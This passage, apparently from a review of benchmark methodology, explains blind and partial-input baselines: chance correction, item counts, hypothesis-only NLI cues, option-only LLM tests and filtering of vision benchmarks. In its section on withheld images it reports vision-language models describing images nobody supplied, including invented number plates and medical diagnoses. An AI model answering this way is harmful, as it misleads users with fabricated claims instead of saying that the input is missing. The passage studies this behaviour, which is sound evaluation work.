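Guessing alone would score 25%, so the retained share of nearly two thirds overstates how much the model can do without the picture. If the blind score were exactly 25%, the side channels would be contributing nothing, but the retained share would still be 0.31. The chance-corrected share would correctly be zero.

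The correction assumes that a system knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses the rest. With everything written as a fraction, its score is p + (1 − p)c, so p = (score − c) / (1 − c). In the example, the model knows 73% of the answers with the picture and 33% without it. Dividing 33 by 73 gives 0.45 again. This is an approximation, because real models also rule out some options and guess among the others.

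The retained share and the chance-corrected share can differ greatly when the blind score is close to chance. In the study by Kang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2% with every input and 34.5% with only the question and its options, which gives a retained share of 0.41 and a chance-corrected share of 0.16.

The corrected share is unstable when the full score is barely above chance, because the formula then divides by a small number. A model with F = 30, B = 28 and c = 25 gets a share of 0.6, and a one-point change in the blind score moves that share by 0.2. The share becomes negative if the blind score is below chance, which can happen when a model refuses to answer and the tester counts refusals as wrong. The chance level also isn't always one divided by the number of options. If 40% of the right answers are "no", a system that always answers "no" scores 40%. For these reasons,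 it is best to report F, B and c along with any share.

A model with a share of 0.45 may still have used the picture whenever it had one, just as a pupil who can answer a reading test without the passage may still use the passage when it is there.

### How many items a test needs

The tester should use the same items with and without the input, because a difference in difficulty between two sets of items could be mistaken for an effect of removing the input. When items are *paired* in this way, only those whose result changes affect the drop in accuracy. If 10% of the items go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right, accuracy drops by 5 percentage points.

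The number of items needed to detect a drop is roughly

n = 7.85 × (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the drop and d is the share of items whose result changes in either direction. The factor 7.85 is the usual one for an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. In the example, δ = 0.05 and d = 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15:

n = 7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0025) / 0.0025 = 7.85 × 59 ≈ 463

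So the tester needs about 460 items. With separate sets of questions and scores of 80% and 75%, a similar calculation gives about 1,090 items in *each* set. Pairing helps less if many answers change in both directions. If 15% of the answers go from right to wrong and 10% go from wrong to right, the drop is still 5 points, but the tester needs about 780 items.

Many tests are smaller than this. Kang and colleagues, for example, used 273 items. With that many items and the changes in the first example, a single run would detect a 5-point drop only about 58% of the time, so failing to find one would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the channel.

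Repeated runs address another source of error, random variation. A language model may answer the same question differently each time it is asked, and random noise may hide an important detail in one version of a picture but not in another. Kang and colleagues used up to three random versions of each kind of damage that involved chance. In the conditions they checked, the worst version scored 1.4 to 2.6 points below the average, which is a large difference if the tester is looking for a 5-point drop. Retraining adds further variation because two networks trained on the same data can turn out differently, so Hooker and colleagues trained five networks.

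Repeating a run doesn't add new questions, however. Three runs on 273 questions produce 819 answers, but if the questions happen to be unusually easy, they are easy in all three runs. Kang and colleagues therefore averaged the runs for each question before calculating a *confidence interval*, a range of values for the drop that are reasonably compatible with the data. They used *bootstrapping*, in which a computer draws 273 questions at random from the original 273, allowing the same question to be drawn more than once, and calculates the drop for that selection. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

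An interval that includes zero calls for caution. Kang and colleagues tested whether damaging several inputs at once was worse than the most harmful damage to a single input. For one model, the extra loss was 0.7 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.7. They count this as significant because another test, which looks only at the items whose results changed, came out positive. The two methods disagree, so the extra loss is uncertain, and it is small in any case.

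A tester who closes many channels will get some false alarms. If the model uses none of 20 channels and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tester should expect one on average. Kang and colleagues corrected for this by requiring stronger evidence when they made several comparisons.

Pairing can be lost unnoticed if some items drop out. In the same study, annotators threw out damaged pictures and recordings they could no longer understand. At the highest level of damage, they rejected 83% of the pictures with covered areas and 52% of the darkened ones. The remaining items were probably easier than average, and several models appeared to do slightly better on darkened pictures than on the originals. To avoid this, the tester can recalculate the score on the originals using only the items that remain.

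## Language tests with the question or passage removed

A *partial-input test* gives the system only part of each item, such as the answer options without the question. Text suits this kind of test because a tester can remove a sentence without replacing it.

### Judging two sentences from one

Some of the clearest early results came from *natural language inference*. In this task, a system is given a premise and a hypothesis and must label the pair *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, *contradiction* if it makes it definitely false, and *neutral* otherwise. A system given only the hypothesis should do no better than a program that always gives the most common label.

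Two teams trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, beat always guessing the most common label on six of ten data sets. On SNLI, a Stanford collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, their classifier scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for that guess. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, scored 67.0% on SNLI with a simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

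The wording gave the labels away because of how SNLI's creators collected the hypotheses. They showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for one hypothesis of each kind. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the data set contains three hypotheses, which make these claims:

- Entailment: the dock has "at least three people" on it.
- Neutral: the woman sells her sticks "to help provide for her family".
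- Contradiction: she is "not taking money" for them.

A reader who knows the workers' habits can label all three sentences without the caption. To write something safely true, workers made a detail vaguer, as in "at least three people". They often added a motive to make a sentence neutral, and added "not" to make one false. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 uses of "Nobody" and 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping" were in contradictions. Workers could contradict almost any photographed activity by saying the person was asleep. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their worked example described two running dogs as "animals outdoors" and had puppies running "to catch a stick".

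Other data sets had other cues. In one, an automatic process had replaced words in true sentences, and the false hypotheses were often ungrammatical. In another, the hypotheses made claims such as "Experts were sentient" or "The campaign was sentient". The classifier scored 86.6% on these without the premise, higher than the best published result for systems that used the premise. Knowing that experts are people and campaigns are not helps in judging such claims. Poliak and colleagues distinguished this from accidents of wording, because knowledge of the world is part of understanding language.

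### Reading tests without the passage

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested networks on reading comprehension with either the question or the passage made useless. They paired passages with random questions, or replaced each passage with random words and scattered the possible answers among them. The networks therefore still received inputs in the usual form.

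| Test | Full input | Question only | Passage only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, missing verbs | 52.5% | 55.7% | 36.0% | 10% |
| Children's Book Test, missing names | 74.9% | 50.6% | 40.8% | 10% |
| Who-did-What | 67.0% | 41.8% | 52.2% | about 29% |
| CNN | 77.8% | 25.6% | 38.3% | about 4% |
| SQuAD (partial credit for overlapping words) | 79.1% | 4.0% | 14.8% | very low |

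In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 consecutive sentences from a story and fills in a word missing from the next one. When the word is a verb, the model can often predict it from that sentence alone, so the story adds little. The network in the first row did slightly better without the story.

Who-did-What removes a person's name from the first sentence of a news article and supplies a second article about the same events. With the second article but no usable question, the network still picked the right name about half the time. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that it had memorised facts about particular people. Scores fell much further on the CNN test, which replaces names with codes to prevent this. SQuAD, which requires the system to mark the answer in the passage instead of choosing from a short list, was the hardest to answer with the question or passage removed.

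Some reading comprehension questions written for people can also be answered without the passage. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (2022) attributes this partly to general knowledge and partly to options that a test-taker can rule out from the question alone. If a passage about France comes with a question about the capital of France, a right answer is no evidence that the test-taker read the passage.

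### Language models with only the answer options

The classifiers of 2018 had to learn each data set's patterns from thousands of training examples. A large language model needs few examples or none, so the tester only has to leave the question out of the prompt.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) gave four openly available models only the answer choices from three benchmarks, ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where guessing gives about 25%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped.

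Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, extended the test to 17 models and six benchmarks. On MMLU, almost all the models kept more than half of their full score without the questions, but a low-scoring model could do this by guessing. LLaMA-2-7B scored only 42.6% with the questions, so guessing would keep 59% of its score. Qwen2-72B kept 59% of its score, falling from 82.7% to 48.8%, but its blind score was far above chance, and its chance-corrected share was 0.41. The HellaSwag result is harder to explain by guessing. InternLM-2.5-7B scored 89.2% with the scene and 74.9% without it, a corrected share of 0.78.

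Cao and colleagues left out chat models, which may have learned to refuse to answer a prompt that contains no question. Such refusals would lower the blind score even if the options contained cues.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, a 2025 study, removed both the passage and the question from reading tests. Commercial language models still scored higher on all five benchmarks than they would have by always choosing the most common answer.

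Models that reason step by step before answering can also choose correct answers without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on ARC, MMLU and the graduate-level benchmark Super GPQA. All scored well above chance with only the options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy in at least 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the question was included, but in only 15 when the models saw just the options, where longer reasoning added little.

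The same study shows why full scores should be compared with blind scores. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered Super GPQA immediately, they scored about as well without the question as with it, so their full scores are weak evidence that they were using the question. The gap widened noticeably when the models reasoned before answering.

In *From Small to Large* (September 2026), Nananukul and Kejriwal gave 14 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, only the options from 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to write each missing question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each attempt matched the original. The strongest models succeeded about a quarter of the time. This rate is striking because the same four drugs could be the options in questions about many different patients, but the models could have either inferred the questions or remembered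 them. On the ordinary version of the test, the models were still accurate on questions they had failed to reconstruct. This is some evidence that their scores don't depend mainly on remembered questions, although a model may have seen a question without being able to reproduce it.

### Shortcuts or intelligent guessing

Researchers disagree about whether success without the question is a flaw. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a shortcut built into the multiple-choice format, since a model only has to tell the right option from the wrong ones, and proposes scoring freely written answers instead. Cao and colleagues mainly blame contamination of the training data. On the other side, Balepur and colleagues (2024, 2025) found that models often infer the missing question.

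*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an item that a model could answer correctly in two ways without seeing the question. The options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because soda is the only drink on the list. It might also infer from the other three options, which are hard to dispose of, that the question is about recycling, and choose the can because it is recyclable. Only the inference about recycling uses the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

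In one of three experiments supporting their explanation, Cao and colleagues shuffled the options. Scores barely changed, so the models were not just favouring certain positions. In another, they kept each right answer but replaced the wrong options with wrong options from other questions. Qwen2-72B's MMLU score fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, which they took as a sign that models remember particular sets of options. But the replacement also removes hints a model would need to infer the question, because the new wrong options are unrelated to it.

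In the third experiment, LLaMA-2-7B was trained on test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its score when shown only the answer options rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Contamination can therefore produce high blind scores. The experiment doesn't show whether contamination produced the released models' scores, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what was in those models' training data.

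The 2024 study by Balepur and colleagues found no strong evidence of memorisation. In one version of their test, all four options were copies of the right answer, so a model could beat chance only by remembering the correct letter, and models rarely did. This test would miss a model that had memorised the answer's text but not its letter, and Cao's shuffling experiment suggests that letters matter little. The results of the two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

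The same 2024 study also asked models to judge each option separately as true or false. A model that called two options true, one of them correct, got half a point, as if it had guessed between them. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they were using relations among the options as well as the appeal of each one. On HellaSwag, two of the three models compared scored higher when judging the options separately, as one would expect if the right answer can be recognized by its style.

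Finally, the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as the plain options-only prompt. They examined 43 cases in which LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question for ARC and chosen the right option. In 42% of them, LLaMA-2's question meant the same as the original.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports a similar result for reading tests, where prompting models to eliminate options, or to imagine a passage that would support one, gave accuracies close to those with the options alone. But two methods can have the same accuracy and succeed on different items. In the 2024 study, the two methods' agreement on which items they got right averaged 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so inferring the question is probably only part of what the models do.

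Stating what a score is supposed to show settles part of the dispute. A model that infers the missing ARC question about recycling and answers it has used some knowledge of school science, which is relevant if the score is supposed to show that knowledge. But the item is a poor test of whether the model understands the questions it is given, however clever the inference. A reading test is supposed to show that the model can read the passage, and answering from an imagined passage doesn't show that.

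*BenchMarker*, a program for checking multiple-choice tests, has three strong models answer each item from the options alone and then guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if they choose the right option and the guessed question does not match the original. When GPT-5 judged the match, it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. This rule suits tests of knowledge but is too lenient for tests of reading. It can also pass an item whose question the models have memorised.

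### What reasoning traces can settle

A *reasoning trace* is the text a model produces while working towards an answer. Balepur and colleagues (2025) sorted 180 traces by strategy, all from ARC questions where the models saw only the answer options. Some strategies were plainly superficial, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements, grouped the options or guessed the question. Given oil, coal, trees and aluminium, one model identified aluminium as the only metal and trees as the only renewable resource, then chose trees because a question about renewable resources seemed more likely.

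On ARC, the question a model guessed matched the original 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, but only 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. Superficial strategies were more common in the failures. These results fit the view that guessing the question helps models find the answer, but a model that had memorized the item could produce the same pattern. None of the guessed questions repeated the original word for word, but the researchers could not rule out memorization.

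The traces would be misleading if the models chose their answers for other reasons and then wrote a justification. To check, the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict each model's choice from its trace, and its predictions were right more than 90% of the time. They also altered 42 items, for example by duplicating the right answer or replacing an option with "banana". The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

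These checks could have exposed a trace unrelated to the answer, but they can't show that a trace is complete. GPT-5 would also be able to predict the choice from a justification written after the fact. A banana is easy to notice among three scientific purposes, but a subtler cue, such as the slight differences in style in SNLI, could influence a model without appearing in its trace.

Traces are more useful as a source of hypotheses that a tester can check by changing the item. One ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, reasoning in its trace that it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the right answer with a kitchen item, such as a gas stove, the model no longer chose it.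 This confirms the trace for one item, and a tester could check many others the same way.

A trace produced without the question is also poor evidence of how the model works when it has the question. In traces from the complete items, the researchers found that the model usually made superficial remarks after it had solved the problem, to check its answer.

### When the partial-input test fails

A data set can have shortcuts even if a system falls to chance without the premise. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) constructed such data sets in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*.

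In the simplest, they copied every SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the label itself. The hypothesis alone is now useless, because each one occurs equally often with all three labels. A system with the full input can read off the answer and score 100%. Testing the premise alone would reveal this trick, so they built a version that survives both tests. They added a meaningless code word to each sentence, chosen so that the pair of words determined the label:

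| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each row and each column contains every label once, so a system given only the A in the premise or only the B in the hypothesis has a one-in-three chance of choosing the right label. A system given both can choose correctly by learning the nine combinations, without learning any English.

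Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. Their classifier, based on the language model BERT, scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. They called the 29.9% of items it missed with the hypothesis alone "hard". Adding only the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain of 4.5 points, equal to 15% of the hard items.

One of the newly solved items had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying". The classifier labeled it "entailment" from the hypothesis alone, but correctly labeled it "contradiction" when given the added word "camera". Training captions that ended in "camera" often described a smiling child, so a crying child usually contradicted them. Feng and colleagues regard the noun as a trivial cue because it looks useless to a person. This is a little too strict, since people do smile at cameras, but the classifier was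 certainly not comparing the two full sentences.

A low blind score also depends on which system took the test. SWAG, a benchmark of sentence continuations, uses wrong answers selected to defeat a set of simple classifiers, including some given only part of the input. BERT, a much stronger model, then solved it easily with the full input. Feng and colleagues suggest that such a benchmark may be just hard enough to defeat the classifiers used to build it.

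### When a model could ignore the context

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model takes a shortcut because one exists. Gururangan and colleagues came close to this when they concluded that networks that read both sentences rely heavily on the wording of the hypothesis. They had divided the SNLI test into easy items, which their hypothesis-only program got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three networks that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

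The same figures show how much the network gained from something other than those cues. The easy items made up 67% of the test and the hard ones 33%. The network gained 0.33 × 72.7 = 24.0 points over the simple program on the hard items and lost 0.67 × 6.6 = 4.4 points on the easy ones. If it had only repeated the simple program's guesses, it would have got every hard item wrong. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which applies partial-input tests to language models that judge where an AI agent went wrong, recommends reporting losses as well as gains, because a score on hard items alone leaves out the losses.

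Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested directly whether models use context. They took items that a partial-input model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. One premise described a little girl walking an ox in a green field, with the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert. In the new premise, the ox was carrying her through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same label as before and be wrong.

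The researchers made 300 such changes to SNLI items and 300 to items from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The language model RoBERTa, trained on the original data with all its cues, got about 73% of the changed SNLI items right and about 75% of the others. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24%, so the new premises had not introduced another obvious cue.

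RoBERTa used the context unevenly. When the label changed from neutral to entailment, it was right only 42% of the time, below the 70% that Srikanth and Rudinger give as the general level. On some of the related items, it remained highly confident in its old answer. Their title's claim that models "don't" ignore context is therefore too broad, but the experiment does show that this model learned to use the premise despite training on data with strong cues. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, extended the method to more tasks and found that reliance on partial input varies with the task and the data.

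## Visual tests with the image withheld

A tester can run a partial-input test on questions about pictures by leaving the picture out. A system that needs the picture should either reply that it is missing or score at chance. *Vision-language models*, which accept both text and images, often answer anyway and score above chance.

### Describing images that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, birds and number plates. They sent models the questions without any images, then used GPT-5 to check whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. They call a reply a *mirage* if it does neither. Every model they tested, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average.

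The replies were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" as the number on a Texas plate and said there were exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, falsely stating that one image was attached. "Normal" was a common answer, but the model gave more diagnoses of disease in total, including heart attacks and melanoma. The 200 original questions did not say that an image was attached. When the researchers added an instruction to those questions to rely on the visual evidence, as many benchmark prompts do, most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on ten subject areas, found rates of 57.3%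 to 75.0% in 14 models.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this behaviour to training. Training reduces a model's *loss*, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. They compare the best possible model that uses the image with the best possible model that ignores it. The difference in average loss is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

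Here A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and I is the amount by which the image reduces it. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the wording leaves both answers equally likely, the image provides one bit of information per question. If the wording makes one answer 99% likely, the image provides only 0.08 bits, so training does little to make the model use it.

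Training data also contain no questions with missing images, so training never penalises a model for answering one. Ahmed and colleagues added blank and wrong images to the training data, with a refusal as the correct reply. The mirage rate on such images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. General refusal training did not have this effect, which supports their explanation. But in four training runs of one model, the model also refused 3.5–25% of questions that came with the right image.

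A model that produces mirages may still use real images. A tester can't tell from a reply alone whether a description of a real image came from the image, so *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for evidence inside the network.

### Blind scores on six benchmarks

Asadi's team next tested four leading models of late 2025 on six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or video frames. Three of the benchmarks are medical or biological: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical exams). The others are MMMU-Pro (college subjects) and two video tests, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. Without images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their full scores. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

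These percentages are the share of its with-image score that a model keeps without the images, so they include lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions were all yes-or-no, so a model that scored 80% with images could score 50% by guessing at random, which is 63% of its original score.

For three of the benchmarks, the researchers give exact counts for three models, which makes it possible to correct for chance. MicroVQA has 1,042 questions with five options each. GPT-5.1 got 456 right without images, or 43.8%, and 61.5% with them. Its chance-corrected share is

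(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 0.57

Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 questions (32.1%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, which gives a share of only 0.25. The table shows the same calculation for all nine model-benchmark pairs, with chance set at 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without | Gain (points) | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
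| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 | 0.25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 21.6 | 0.52 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 16.7 | 0.64 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 | 0.31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 0.45 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 0.57 |
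| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 0.35 |

Asadi and colleagues state that in every pair they tested, accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added. Their own results include two exceptions, both from Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 32.1% blind on MicroVQA and gained 36.7 points from the images, and it scored 37.9% blind on MedXpertQA-MM and gained 39.9 points. The comparison also favors the blind scores, because they include guessing. After subtracting the chance level, the blind part is larger in only five of the nine pairs, those with a share above 0.5.

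Even so, the lowest blind score in the table is 12 points above chance, so the text alone reveals a good deal about the answers. The MMMU-Pro result is notable because the benchmark's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer. Contamination may have contributed to the blind scores. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests that the model had learned something about these benchmarks in training.

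The team also tested a much smaller model on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions and answers, without the images. On the held-out test questions, it beat all the leading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to X-rays it had never received. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions in its original training.

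ReXVQA's text therefore contains a strong shortcut, though this result doesn't show that the leading models use it. We also can't learn much about radiology from the comparison with radiologists, because the small model had trained on 100,000 questions with the same wording patterns and the radiologists had not. But a system trained on ReXVQA could beat radiologists on the test without being able to read an X-ray.

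### Telling the model that the image is missing

The prompts in the blind runs did not mention that the image was missing. The MicroVQA prompt still told models to answer "based on the microscopy image". The researchers reran GPT-5.1 on the three benchmarks in the table, this time telling it that they had removed the image and asking for its best guess and its reasons.

Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers 30 subjects, and with the warning GPT-5.1 scored lower in 23 of them, higher in five and the same in two. If the warning made no difference, a split this uneven would occur about once in a thousand tries.

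Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons cautiously from the clues in the question when it is told to guess, but also draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark when it behaves as though an image were there. The experiment can't establish this, because the new instruction both revealed that the image was missing and asked for a guess, and a model might reason less thoroughly when asked to guess. The researchers call their account of the mechanism inferential.

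Many benchmark designers look for leaky questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Whatever the explanation for the result, they will miss some questions that the model would have answered correctly without the warning. Removing the image without a warning also allows a cleaner comparison with the full score, because only the image changes.

### Deleting the questions that models answer blind

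*Mirage* proposes B-Clean, a method for repairing existing benchmarks. The tester gives every model in the comparison the questions without the images, deletes each question that any model answered correctly, and compares the models on the remaining questions with the images restored. With the three models in the table, this cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240, MedXpertQA-MM from 2,000 to 514 and MMMU-Pro from 1,730 to 428.

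Many of the deleted questions may have had nothing wrong with them. Suppose that the text of a five-option question gives away nothing at all, and three models guess independently. Each guess is wrong with probability 0.8, so all three are wrong with probability 0.8³ = 0.51. B-Clean would therefore delete

1 − 0.8³ = 49%

of perfectly sound questions. With ten models it would delete 89%.

Luck seems to have played a large part in the models' blind successes on MicroVQA. If the three models' successes had been independent of one another, 219 questions would have survived, and 240 did. If all three had been answering the same leaky questions, their successes would have overlapped much more, and more questions would have survived. The models may have ruled out an option or two on most questions and guessed among the rest. The overlap was greater on the other two benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, for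 example, independence predicts about 251 survivors, but there were 428.

The surviving questions are also a biased sample, because every model got all of them wrong from the text alone. A model that is given the picture but can't interpret it may well fall back on the same wrong answer, so it can score below chance.

After cleaning, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro 23.2%. Pure guessing on 240 five-option questions would usually score between 15% and 25%. Gemini 3 Pro scored in this range even though it does use the images, which raised its score on the full benchmark by 36.7 points. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 of the original questions correctly with images, and B-Clean deleted all but 37 of those. GPT-5.1's score fell partly because B-Clean removed leaky questions and partly because it selected questions the model was likely to get wrong, and we can't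 tell from the cleaned score how much each contributed.

Scores on the other two benchmarks stayed well above chance, at 39% to 52% on MedXpertQA-MM and 67% to 73% on MMMU-Pro. The models' rankings changed on both, which the researchers take as a sign that text-based answers had inflated the original rankings. But the only change on each was that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, and they finished within two points of each other, which is too small a gap to rank them reliably with about 500 questions.

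The researchers caution that B-Clean isn't guaranteed to remove every leaky question. They offer it only for comparing the models used in the cleaning, because its scores are not absolute measures and can't be compared with those of other models.

Other studies show the selection effect directly. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) used one model's blind answers to filter a video test. On the remaining questions, the same model scored 19.3% blind, compared with 25.7% for guessing. A fairer check uses a model that played no part in the filtering. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) did this for reading questions with the passage removed, and the new model scored 33%, compared with 25% for guessing.

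Blind filtering can delete many sound questions and still leave many that a stronger model can answer blind. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 answered 51.5% of a set of legal questions from the options alone, even though the set had been filtered against Claude Haiku 4.5.

Rules that delete fewer questions reduce the first problem. The video study deleted a question only if the model answered it correctly in all three of its blind runs, with the options in a different order each time. A model guessing at random among four options would do that for about one question in 64. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) deletes a question when the average blind score of a group of models is at least two thirds. *DatBench* (2026) deletes one only when more models answer it correctly than would be expected from guessing. But such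 rules don't remove the bias, as the 19.3% in the video study shows.

### Repairing questions instead

A tester who suspects a particular cue can edit it out and keep the question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, did this with medical questions from six data sets, 7,706 in all. They rank the evidence that a question has a shortcut on a ladder with four rungs:

1. A program or a model flags a possible cue.
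2. Models can still answer the question with part of the input missing.
3. Models' answers change after a *matched repair*, a minimal edit that removes the cue and leaves the right answer unchanged.
4. Medical experts confirm that the edited question is still valid and that the edit weakened the cue.

For the second rung, they tested 13 configurations of openly available models, counting some models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

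| Input | Accuracy | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% | 1 |
| Question and options | 53.96% | 0.79 |
| Image and options | 43.84% | 0.54 |
| Options only | 29.71% | 0.19 |
| Guessing | about 22% | 0 |

The models kept nearly four fifths of their above-chance performance without the image. Some of this performance reflects legitimate medical knowledge, because the questions include the patient's history, which a doctor could also often use to narrow down the diagnosis. The history is a side channel only if the score is supposed to show that the model can read the image.

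The matched repairs targeted three cues in the answer options. In the first group of questions, the right option was the longest, so GPT-5.4 lengthened one or two wrong options, for instance by spelling out an abbreviation. In the second, only the right option contained a certain kind of phrase, such as a location or a range. In the third, wrong options contained words such as "always" or "only", which make an option easy to reject. The researchers ran 17 model configurations 20 times on each version of each question.

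| Cue removed | Pairs of questions | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Right option has a distinctive phrase of place or range | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options use absolute words | 101 | −3.50 points |

Removing the length cue lowered the score of Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, by 10.7 points. It lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 1.8 points, and the confidence interval for that drop includes zero.

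An edit could lower scores simply by making a question harder, so the researchers checked which options models chose. After the length repair, models chose the lengthened options 9.5 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.9 points less often. General difficulty would have spread the errors across the wrong options. But lengthening a wrong option might also make it more convincing, so the researchers tried shortening the right option and leaving the wrong ones unchanged. Given only the options, models then chose the right one 6.8 points less often. In the 71 cases where the right option was no longer the longest, they chose the longest wrong option 4.8 points more often, even though its text was unchanged. On 21 questions whose text had stayed the same, the score barely changed.

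Experts reviewed 150 of the edited questions and judged 142 valid, with minor concerns about the other eight. The length cue is therefore one of the better-supported shortcuts in the literature, but it explains only a small part of the blind score. The right option was the longest in about 22% of the questions. Even if editing lowered accuracy by 6.58 points on all of those, the overall score would fall by only 1.4 points.

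The images also contained possible cues, such as arrows and circles drawn to point out a finding. In 200 cases, the researchers erased the marks and tested the models again. Accuracy fell by 3.75 points for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B but by only 0.05 for GPT-5.4. Some models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost almost no accuracy without them, so mentioning a cue is poor evidence that a model depends on it.

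### Below chance without the image

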